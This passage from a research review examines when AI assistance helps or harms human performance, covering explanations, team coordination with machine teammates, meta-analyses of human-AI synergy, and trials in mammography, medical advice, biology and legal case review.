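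Participants needed a lot of help to use even these explanations. An experimenter guided them through the display and had them read explanations aloud and think about what they meant. Some still rejected correct explanations because they could not imagine a person failing that way. Others thought of the agent as a frightened or overwhelmed player, which would not have helped them predict a fault that depended on an odd number of marines.

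### Explanations from language models

Language models can argue fluently for almost any answer, so their mistakes can be persuasive. Recent experiments suggest that people can sometimes recognize these mistakes. In Kong and colleagues' 2026 analysis of ChatBench, workers who read Llama's responses were better at judging its answers than a rule based on its past accuracy.

In another 2026 study, by Gor and colleagues, quiz teams had both explanations and confidence scores, but the scores were a poor guide to which answer was right. Confidence scores worked far better on the beer reviews, so their value depends on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Neither of these newer studies compared answers with and without explanations, so we can't tell from them how much the explanations contributed.

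Training may affect whether people use such information. Defense One (2026) reports a study that compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust a chatbot when it was wrong. They were also more likely to look at its confidence indicators, which few ordinary users do. The academy teaches cadets to match their trust to a system's accuracy. But cadets also differ from the public in age, education and how they were selected, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from training.

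### Which failures have caused a loss

None of these experiments found that a poor explanation made people perform worse than they would have without help. Most could not have detected such an effect, because they compared different explanations and had no group working alone.

People in the convoy study accepted more than half of the agent's wrong suggestions when they saw no reasons, but nobody did the task without the agent, so the study can't show whether it made them perform worse. The student drone pilots fell below their baseline with a weak alarm. That experiment did not vary the explanation, however, so it can't show that a better explanation would have prevented the loss.

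An explanation can be too slow to use. The Minecraft experts took longer with explanations than when they used the same agent without them. Whether they would have been faster alone remains unknown.

Neither the Amidar experiment nor the work by Dzindolet and colleagues showed that an explanation nobody can check makes a team perform worse. The Amidar experiment revealed a false explanation before any operator had to depend on it, so it did not measure an effect on a team. Dzindolet and colleagues found unwarranted trust, which makes worse team performance more likely but does not show that it occurred.

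Explanations can make wrong advice persuasive. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people given the AI's explanations did better on all three tasks than people working alone. The explanations did harm only when the AI was wrong, and even then not on every task. But the researchers had chosen an AI about as accurate as the workers, so people who accepted its advice indiscriminately would not have lowered their average accuracy much. The danger should be greatest when an AI gives fluent explanations to someone who is clearly better at the task.

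## What the machine must tell the rest of the team

An explanation on one operator's screen doesn't help colleagues who can't see it, and some of them depend on the machine without having chosen to use it. Suppose a drone's pilot hands the flying over to an autopilot. The crew's photographer still has to set the camera for the drone's height and speed, which the autopilot now controls. The autopilot makes the pilot's job easier, but if it changes height and only the pilot can see this, the photographs may be useless.

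Help that one member of a team can turn off may still be unavoidable for the others. The pilot can switch the autopilot off, but the photographer can't ignore it, because it is flying the aircraft that carries the camera. The argument that optional help cannot hurt fails here because it depends on everyone being able to ignore help they dislike.

A well-informed operator could pass everything on, but that is extra work. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called that person to make sure. He had to do an aide's job because the display did not show him who else had the information.

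People may also fail to notice when they lose track of their teammates. *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on teams to find out what automation in nuclear plants would need to do. It reports that people tend to think that knowing what is happening in the system tells them what their colleagues are thinking and doing. Team members who lose track of one another in this way sometimes fail to check each other's work.

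### Seeing, predicting and redirecting the machine

People who depend on a machine's work need to see its state (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and change what it is doing (directability). Transparency covers the first two, but a fully transparent machine can still be impossible to redirect.

According to Klein and colleagues, people who work together must agree to do so, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea, the shared mental model, which includes how the task works and who is responsible for what.

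From these needs, Klein and colleagues derive ten challenges for a machine that is to be a good team member. It must:

1. keep to the agreement to work together, and signal when it can't do its part
2. model what the other members intend and whether they are having trouble
3. be predictable, and be able to predict others
4. let people redirect it
5. make its status and intentions obvious
6. interpret other members' signals about theirs
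7. negotiate goals when the situation changes
8. plan in a way that lets others revise the plan as work goes on
9. help direct attention to what matters without overwhelming people
10. help keep down the time and effort that coordination takes.

An autopilot that compensates for ice on a wing shows why observability matters. The aircraft keeps flying normally, so the crew may not notice the problem until the autopilot is close to the limit of what it can correct. They then take over late and unprepared. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues say such alarms tend to sound too early or too late, because the right threshold depends on the situation. A display that showed how much the autopilot was correcting would let the crew see the problem develop.

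Predictability can conflict with other good qualities. An agent that adapts to its operator's way of working may become harder to predict, and the operator may then be reluctant to adapt to it. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argue that more capable machines need to communicate more. They use David Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for machines that do a great deal without giving people the signals they need to work alongside them.

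People most need to be able to direct a machine when it is wrong and has control. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to take back control. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died. In a quiz study with much lower stakes (Gor and colleagues, 2026), most teams gained points by silencing an AI teammate, which the pilots effectively could not do.

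The ten challenges come from theory and from cases like these. A designer can't tell from them how much a team loses when a machine fails to meet one.

### A partner that made no mistakes

To measure the effect of poor coordination, researchers have to separate it from the effect of wrong output. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) did this in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* with a software agent that never made a mistake, unlike the one in Space Navigator.

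The experiment used a simulation with nine rooms containing coloured blocks. A player and an agent each controlled a figure, and together they had to deliver blocks to a drop-off area in a set order of colours. They could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent remembered every room it had visited and did each task efficiently. It reported when it had finished a task, but gave no other information about what it was doing or had found.

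Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played once at four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the player told the agent to do | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One step at a time, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Several steps at once, such as going to a room and entering it | How to carry out those steps |
| 3 | Find a colour or deliver it | Which room to search next |
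| 4 | Achieve the goal | Everything, including which block to fetch |

As autonomy rose, players gave fewer commands and found the agent less demanding to work with. They also found it harder to understand what the agent was doing and predict what it would do next. Both trends were statistically significant.

The effect on speed is much less certain. As autonomy increased, the average time to finish improved at first and then got worse, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). They point out that the highest level was not the fastest for 83% of players, but this is not strong evidence. If all four levels were equally fast, each would be the fastest for about a quarter of players, so the figure would be about 75% by chance alone. With 24 players, the difference is two people.

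The errors fit the explanation better. At level 4, the player and the agent sometimes carried blocks of the same colour at the same time, so one of them wasted effort. This rarely happened at the other levels, where the player chose the colour for both. The agent also got in the player's way at doorways far more often at level 4. Players lost only ten blocks in all 96 games, five at level 4 and three at level 1, by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Johnson and colleagues attribute the losses at level 1 to the work of giving so many commands, and those at level 4 to players not knowing what the agent was doing, but ten blocks are too few to confirm either explanation.

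The agent spent much less time idle at the higher levels, yet the team did not clearly finish sooner. Fifteen of the 24 players thought the level 3 team performed best. Only four chose level 4, which would have come first if the agent were judged by how busy it was. Players also ranked the level 3 agent first as the one they would like to play with again. One player described it as automatic but still under control.

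Johnson and colleagues didn't test anyone working without an agent, so the experiment can't show that assistance made performance worse. A person working alone would probably have taken longer, since one figure would have had to carry every block. They also didn't test a pair of people or the level 4 agent alone, although that agent could have finished the task without a person.

The experiment also doesn't show how much better communication would have helped, because the agent was equally silent at every level. Level 4 also took away the player's choice of which block the agent fetched, and that alone could have caused the duplicated work. Repeating the experiment with a level 4 agent that announced each colour before fetching it would separate the two explanations. If the duplication disappeared, that would suggest the agent's silence had caused it, rather than its autonomy.

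### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

A machine must coordinate with more people when two teammates depend on its work. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports an experiment in which crews of three operated a simulated reconnaissance drone. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the drone and a photographer took pictures of targets. The three could communicate only by text.

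A good photograph required three exchanges in the right order. The navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer told the others whether the picture was good. If the pilot asked for the target's details too late, the drone could arrive before the photographer had set the camera.

The experiment compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each kind. In the first, the pilot was a program built on a computer model of human thinking. In the second, the pilot was a person new to the task, like the other two members. In the third, the pilot was an experienced member of the research team who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on in good time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

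| Average score | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (starting from 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (starting from 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Crews with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as crews with a novice (their scores were 293 and 249, a difference that could be due to chance), but they took longer to get a good photograph once they reached a target. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) reach the same conclusions in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, the journal version of the study. Crews with an expert pilot scored about 60% higher than those with a novice.

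The synthetic pilot seems to have been much better at flying than at working with people. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it averaged 889 points, more than the novice pilots scored in the experiment. With human partners, it averaged 608. Technical faults may explain some of the drop. In four of its 50 missions with human partners, it did not interact with them even when they sent well-formed messages in good time.

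Cooke and colleagues replaced the four missing crew scores with statistical estimates. This makes the comparison of teamwork fairer but hides a failure that a real crew would have had to deal with. If the estimates were close to the average, counting those four missions as zero would have lowered the synthetic crews' average to about 270, still no worse than the novice crews'.

### Passing on information before anyone asks

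In team research, *pushing* means giving teammates information before they ask for it, and *pulling* means asking for it. Crews with the synthetic pilot exchanged the fewest status updates, averaging 14.9, compared with 19.3 for novice crews and 25.5 for expert crews. They also repeated requests most often.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the synthetic crews did more pulling than pushing, but the counts support the narrower claim that these crews' inquiries did not fall with practice. Synthetic crews made 5.5 inquiries in the first mission and 5.8 in the last, while inquiries fell from 14.2 to 7.4 in novice crews and from 17.9 to 12.7 in expert crews. Even in the last mission, synthetic crews made fewer inquiries than either kind of human crew. The people in the human crews were probably learning what their colleagues needed and when, so they had less reason to ask, but the synthetic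 crews showed no sign of this learning.

This may have made surprises harder to handle. Researchers sometimes introduced an unexpected event, such as a new target. An expert crew's odds of handling one successfully were about four times a novice crew's, while crews with a synthetic pilot did no better than novices. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports that crews with the synthetic pilot also coordinated rigidly and reorganised themselves less.

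The expert crews' success suggests that one member who asks for and shares information at the right time can improve the whole team's performance. But the expert was also a better pilot, so the higher scores don't measure the value of communication alone. Isolating that value would have required a comparison with an equally skilled pilot who waited for others to ask.

Like the block-moving game, the experiment has no unaided baseline. It measures the effect of replacing a person with a machine, and the other two members could not have flown the mission without a pilot. A crew short of pilots might reasonably accept a synthetic one that performs like a novice, but a crew with an expert pilot would lose about 100 points by switching to the synthetic one.

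The synthetic pilot's language skills are also out of date. It had trouble with the variety of messages people write, so the researchers gave participants templates to follow. Current language models can read much freer text, but that doesn't ensure they know when a photographer needs a message. Poor language skills also can't explain the 2025 result for teams whose supposed AI member was a human expert. That result suggests that people's beliefs about a teammate can also affect how well a team works.

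### Mistakes the machine has not detected

Klein and colleagues want a machine to signal when it is in trouble, but a machine can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore recommend that displays show the state of the world beside the machine's interpretation of it, so people can notice when the two differ. They give the example of a self-driving car with mud on its sensors, which might treat a clear road as full of obstacles. A message that the car was "avoiding obstacles" would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone find the fault, whereas a camera picture of the empty road beside the car's map of obstacles would reveal it immediately.

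The Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 show why it matters who has the information. Several different problems can lead to such an accident, and each needs a different remedy:

- **The system classifies a friendly aircraft as a threat.** Better classification would reduce these errors, as would keeping batteries far enough apart to avoid false targets on their radars.
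- **The system fires unless someone stops it.** Requiring operators to approve each launch would give them more time, but could also delay a response to a real missile.
- **The display doesn't show how doubtful the classification is.** Extra time is of little use to an operator who sees only the word "missile". The operator also needs the evidence, such as the object's speed and path, and any sign that the radar picture is unreliable.
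- **No link connects the battery to people who know more.** If only another unit knows that the aircraft is friendly, no improvement to the battery's own display can reveal it.

Cummings and colleagues' account supports the view that the first two were problems for Patriot crews, but fixing either one alone might not have saved the aircraft. An operator with a full minute might still have had nothing to check the classification against, and an operator with a good link to another unit might not have been able to use it in the about 15 seconds allowed for a veto.

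The accidents also can't show whether the automation made the crews perform worse than they would have unaided. Crews working by hand might have held their fire and saved both aircraft. They might also have held their fire when a real missile was coming, or shot down other friendly aircraft. To find out, investigators would need to know how often crews make each kind of mistake with and without automation when they face similar targets. An accident is a single outcome, and investigators study it because it went badly. Likewise, the 737 Max crashes are clear evidence of a dangerous design, but they don't measure how pilots perform without automation.

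### The cost of another message

A machine should not tell everyone everything, because messages take time to read and can arrive when people are busy with something more important. Klein and colleagues include both problems in their list of challenges, as controlling the cost of coordination and managing attention.

In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues studied 20 drone crews in which the pilot was always human. Crews that sent more messages tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.34), but with so few crews this could be due to chance. Even if the relationship is real, the messages may not have caused the low scores, because a struggling crew has more to discuss.

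A message can also go unread after it is sent. In another of their experiments, crews communicated by either voice or text. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open text messages. Longer delays were associated with lower scores, but crews using text did not score significantly lower than crews using voice. A ten-second delay matters far more to a photographer about to pass a target than to a navigator planning the next half hour.

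More communication can help in other settings. Joe and colleagues cite a study in which nuclear plant crews handled simulated emergencies better when they communicated more, spoke up about changes in the plant and took more care to confirm that others had understood. The benefit may have come more from the content of their messages than from the amount of communication. Hearing that a pressure has started to rise can change what a colleague does next, but a fifth reminder of the plan probably won't.

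A simple calculation shows when a message from a machine is worth sending. Suppose it takes c seconds to read, goes to n people, and has a chance p of preventing a waste of S seconds. It saves time on average if

pS > nc

Johnson and colleagues give 30 seconds as an example of the time duplicated work could waste in the block-moving game. If a message takes three seconds to read and goes to two people, it saves time if it prevents that waste more than one time in five (6 ÷ 30). If it goes to ten people, reading it takes 30 seconds in total, so it can't save time even if it always works. If it goes only to the person about to fetch the same block, reading it takes three seconds. This calculation leaves out the time people need to get back to what they were doing, so unnecessary messages waste even more time.

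Jalaeian and colleagues rank the ways a machine can present information by how forcefully it intervenes. It can display something, highlight it, make a recommendation, interrupt people's work, stop their work completely or take control. They advise designers to be cautious about the more forceful options, because a misleading interruption can do a lot of harm. For the drone crew, this would mean keeping the drone's height and speed on a display everyone can check, and interrupting the photographer only if a change affects the next picture.

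This advice is plausible but needs testing. Jalaeian and colleagues based their 14 design rules on 120 articles and revised the rules after 21 practitioners used them to judge designs and gave feedback. They did not measure whether teams performed better with machines that followed the rules, and they call for tests in practice. Chen and colleagues describe a similar gap in the wider field, citing a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines, conducted mostly in laboratories. Crews in those studies may have had only a few hours to learn how a machine behaves, while people who work with one every day have months and may need fewer messages from it.

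## How often assistance causes a loss

To count how often help makes people perform worse, researchers need experiments in which some people do the task without it. Many studies of explanations and machine teammates have no such group. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues searched research published between January 2020 and June 2023 for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 results in total because many experiments tested several designs or measures.

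### What the averages mean

Vaccaro and colleagues converted all the results to Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples. It is the team's average score minus the baseline average, divided by the standard deviation of the participants' scores. A g of 0 means no difference, and 0.5 is a medium effect. A five-point gain gives a g of 0.5 if the standard deviation is ten points and 1.0 if it is five, so g does not show how many more cases a team got right.

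Teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If people alone averaged 70% and the standard deviation were always ten points, the team would average about 76%, and the better of the two working alone about 79%. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, reports both comparisons, but readers can easily misread the negative one as evidence that AI usually makes people worse.

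The results depend heavily on which partner is stronger alone.

| | AI stronger alone | Person stronger alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 249 | 121 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.53 | +0.39 |
| Team compared with the person | +0.73 | +0.39 |

When the person is better than the AI, comparing the team with the person alone is the same as comparing it with the better of the two, so both comparisons give 0.39. People therefore gained on average even from AI that was less accurate than they were. The break-even formula for yes-or-no advice implies that they accepted good advice more readily than bad. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

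Teams did worse than the better of the person or machine alone when making decisions (g = −0.27), but seemed to do better when creating something, such as a text or a picture (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Teams did better than people alone on both decisions (g = 0.65) and creative tasks (g = 0.52).

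In one 2022 experiment, people who edited an AI system's summaries of online posts scored below people working alone. Editing raised the quality of the AI's summaries from 4.7 to 5.5 out of 7, but summaries that people wrote themselves scored 5.8.

### A rough estimate of the frequency

An average gain does not show how many results were losses. The 2024 analysis also estimates how much the true effects vary between results, after allowing for chance differences between participants. If the effects follow a bell curve, the average and this spread together give the share of effects below zero.

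| Results | Average g compared with the person alone | Standard deviation of the effects | Estimated share below the unaided baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | 0.63 | 16% |
| AI stronger alone | 0.73 | 0.56 | 10% |
| Person stronger alone | 0.39 | 0.70 | 29% |

By this estimate, help made people perform worse in about one result in six, and in almost three in ten when the person was better than the AI. Some of these losses would be trivial. Counting only those with a g of −0.2 or lower reduces the overall share from 16% to about 9%.

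The estimate assumes that results follow a bell curve, and one published count provides a check on this assumption. When teams are compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, the same method predicts that 58% of results are negative. Among the 315 results for decisions scored by accuracy, 175 (56%) were negative. The estimate describes only the designs that researchers chose to test, so it is not the chance that introducing AI will make a particular workplace perform worse.

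### Why these studies cannot settle the matter for current AI

In the 2024 analysis, 312 of the 370 results came from tasks where the answer was yes or no, or one of several categories. In 65 of the 370, the researchers only simulated the AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate today's leading language models, so the averages may not apply to work with current systems.

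The results also changed within the period. Compared with the better of the human or the machine alone, teams had a g of −0.56 in studies from 2020 and −0.47 in those from 2021, but 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. Better AI may not be the reason for the change, because the tasks and study designs also differed from year to year.

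The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers and finds almost the same pattern. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53; 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35; −0.52 to −0.18). However, only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone.

This shortfall can grow even while AI helps people more. Suppose a person scores 70%, an AI 75% and the team 77%, so the team beats both. If a new AI scores 90% and the team rises to 85%, the person gains 15 points from the help instead of 7, but the team is now five points behind the AI.

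In the newer data, teams did much better than people alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. That fits the older estimate that losses are most common among people who are better than their AI. Teams also did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI did different parts of the work. These patterns come from comparing different experiments, so they do not prove what caused the gains.

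AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent from another company agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers. These checks are small for a review of this size. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the AI systems it covers are probably outdated.

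### Breast screening before and after modern AI

Breast screening is one of the few fields where researchers have compared doctors with and without computer help across several generations of technology. The older systems, called computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared American screening centres that adopted computer-aided detection with centres that did not. After adoption, radiologists recalled more healthy women for further tests without clearly finding more cancers, and their overall accuracy fell. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) found that the system did not improve accuracy on digital mammograms. Radiologists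 who read mammograms both with and without the system missed more cancers when they used it. Neither study assigned the system at random, so differences between the centres or the women may explain part of the results.

An average near zero can hide gains for some people and losses for others. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decision Processes* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 readers examined the same mammograms with and without computer marks. The marks slightly helped the less able readers find the easier cancers, but the most able readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they had the marks. The crossover table for yes-or-no advice would predict this pattern, because an expert has more correct answers to lose.

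Modern AI has done better. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other, AI estimated how likely each mammogram was to show cancer, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms and far less reading for radiologists.

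The Swedish trial tested a whole way of working, so it can't show how much the marks contributed. The AI also determined where the radiologists directed their attention, which the older systems did not. Bad marks are still a danger, since wrong suggestions misled radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but any such harm in the Swedish trial was smaller than the benefit.

### Medical advice for the public

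The strongest recent evidence of a loss comes from a trial in which people used language models to make medical decisions. Bean and colleagues published the trial in 2026, and a revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes it. In the trial, 1,298 members of the public received ten medical scenarios. Some worked with one of three language models, while a control group did not.

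The models handled the scenarios well on their own. People who used the models were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care. They were worse than the control group at identifying the relevant conditions, so assistance caused a loss on that task.

Bean and colleagues found that people and models exchanged incomplete information and that people had difficulty using the models' suggestions. Together, these failures can waste much of a good model's ability. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it has all the symptoms and 50% of the time when the user leaves out an important one. If users give a full account half the time, the model is right 70% of the time. If they then adopt 70% of its correct answers, its advice leads them to the right answer in 49% of cases.

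Lost information explains why users did not match the models. But users also did worse than the control group, so they must also have stopped doing something that people did without a model, such as searching for themselves or thinking longer about the symptoms. A model's score on a medical test cannot show this, because the model usually receives the whole scenario and nobody has to interpret its answer.

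The decisions were simulated, so participants were not ill and could not ask a doctor. Expertise does not guarantee a gain either. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians reasoned about diagnoses with or without a language model. The model did well alone, but physicians with access to it did not do significantly better than those using their usual resources. They missed a possible gain, but there was no sign that they became worse.

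### A lower score that does not establish a loss

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on biology tasks over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and language models. The main measure was whether a person completed a sequence of three tasks.

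Five people with only the internet succeeded (6.6%), compared with four who also had language models (5.2%). One more success in the language-model group would have made the rates almost identical. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

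So few people finished that even a large loss would have been hard to detect. Suppose language models halved the success rate, from 6.6% to 3.3%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 670 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers also used a one-sided test for improvement, because they wanted to know whether the models made novices more capable.

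The other results suggest a small benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including one where the rates were 69% and 55% (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers then combined the evidence from all the tasks, using a model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with language models, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes values below 1, which would mean less success with language models.

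Participants' opinions cannot replace these measurements, because they shifted in opposite directions in the two groups. As the weeks passed, people with language models became less convinced that the models had helped them, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups could search the internet, and both rated YouTube as their most useful resource, so the trial tested what language models add to other help rather than to unaided work.

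### Law students reviewing court cases

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment, which lets the plaintiff win uncontested. Court staff are supposed to check first that the plaintiff has met the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, they spend about four minutes on each debt case, and the files average 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have denied it.

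They then built an AI assistant that judged whether a case met each requirement and quoted the passages in the file that supported its answer. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment is proven and recent enough | 78% | 88% | 87% |
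| Debt balance is proven | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address is proven | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Ownership of the debt is proven | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Evidence shows the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| File includes a sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took 26% less time per requirement. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. These students also scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but this advantage was not statistically significant.

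The quotations probably contributed to the gain because they made the assistant's answers quick to check. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching several pages for a fact. Assisted students still accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

The assistant did not help with every kind of error. Students using it found 17 of the 18 mismatched amounts, compared with 11 for students alone, but they also rejected slightly more valid requests, so their accuracy hardly changed. They caught 12 of the 19 address defects, one fewer than students alone, which is too small a difference to be evidence of harm.

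Worledge and colleagues tested students who were new to this work, and experienced court staff might gain less. But the students working alone had a checklist and more than twice the time that staff usually have, which made them hard to outperform. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in one sample, although six had serious defects. An assistant might therefore help a busy court more than it helped the students, unless staff under time pressure stopped checking the quotations.

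### What distorts the count

Studies without an unaided group can't show whether help caused a loss or a gain, so they can't be counted as either. Leaving them out could bias the count in either direction, depending on which designs researchers leave untested. Both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues also exclude tasks that people can't do alone. Help with such a task can hardly make people perform worse than they would unaided, so losses would be rarer if those tasks were included.

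*Artificial error rates.* Experimenters often make a machine fail frequently so that they can observe enough failures in an hour. Suppose help adds 10 points to accuracy when the machine is right and takes away 30 when it is wrong. If the machine is wrong 30% of the time, people lose two points on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30). If it is wrong 5% of the time, they gain eight. People may check a more reliable machine less, which would make each failure worse. But even if the harm from a failure doubled to 60 points, they would gain 6.5. So experiments with frequent failures can measure how people respond to a wrong answer but exaggerate how often help does net harm.

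Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis for *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2025). The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Over 30 cases, an AI system that is right 90% of the time makes about three mistakes, and without feedback its user may not recognise any of them.

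Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, teams had a g of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This fits the idea that people need to see results before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. But no study varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do this.

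Short experiments can also miss losses, because skills take time to fade. The Polish colonoscopy study is the best-known attempt to measure this in practice, but its result is disputed. Margondai and colleagues note that neither the number of growths found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Journals may be more likely to publish studies in which AI helped. Suppose help causes a loss in 30 of 100 experiments, and journals publish 90% of the gains but half of the losses. Readers would see 63 gains and 15 losses, and conclude that losses occur 19% of the time. In both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which is a warning sign of selective publication. However, small experiments may also differ in other ways, and a standard method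 for estimating missing studies found none in the 2026 data. If journals have published losses less often than gains, the estimate of one in six is too low.

Research on automation failures probably has the opposite selection bias, because many laboratory experiments deliberately test what happens when an aid fails. Someone who read only that research would expect losses to be far more common than someone who read only trials of new AI products would.

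Some of these losses were measured with AI systems that have since improved. METR's trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed developers down, but its later, less certain estimates suggest that newer tools save time. Better AI should make losses from wrong advice rarer, because it gives fewer wrong answers and outperforms more of the people who use it. It may do less to reduce losses from poor communication. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models already did well alone, but people who used them were worse at identifying the medical condition than people who did not.
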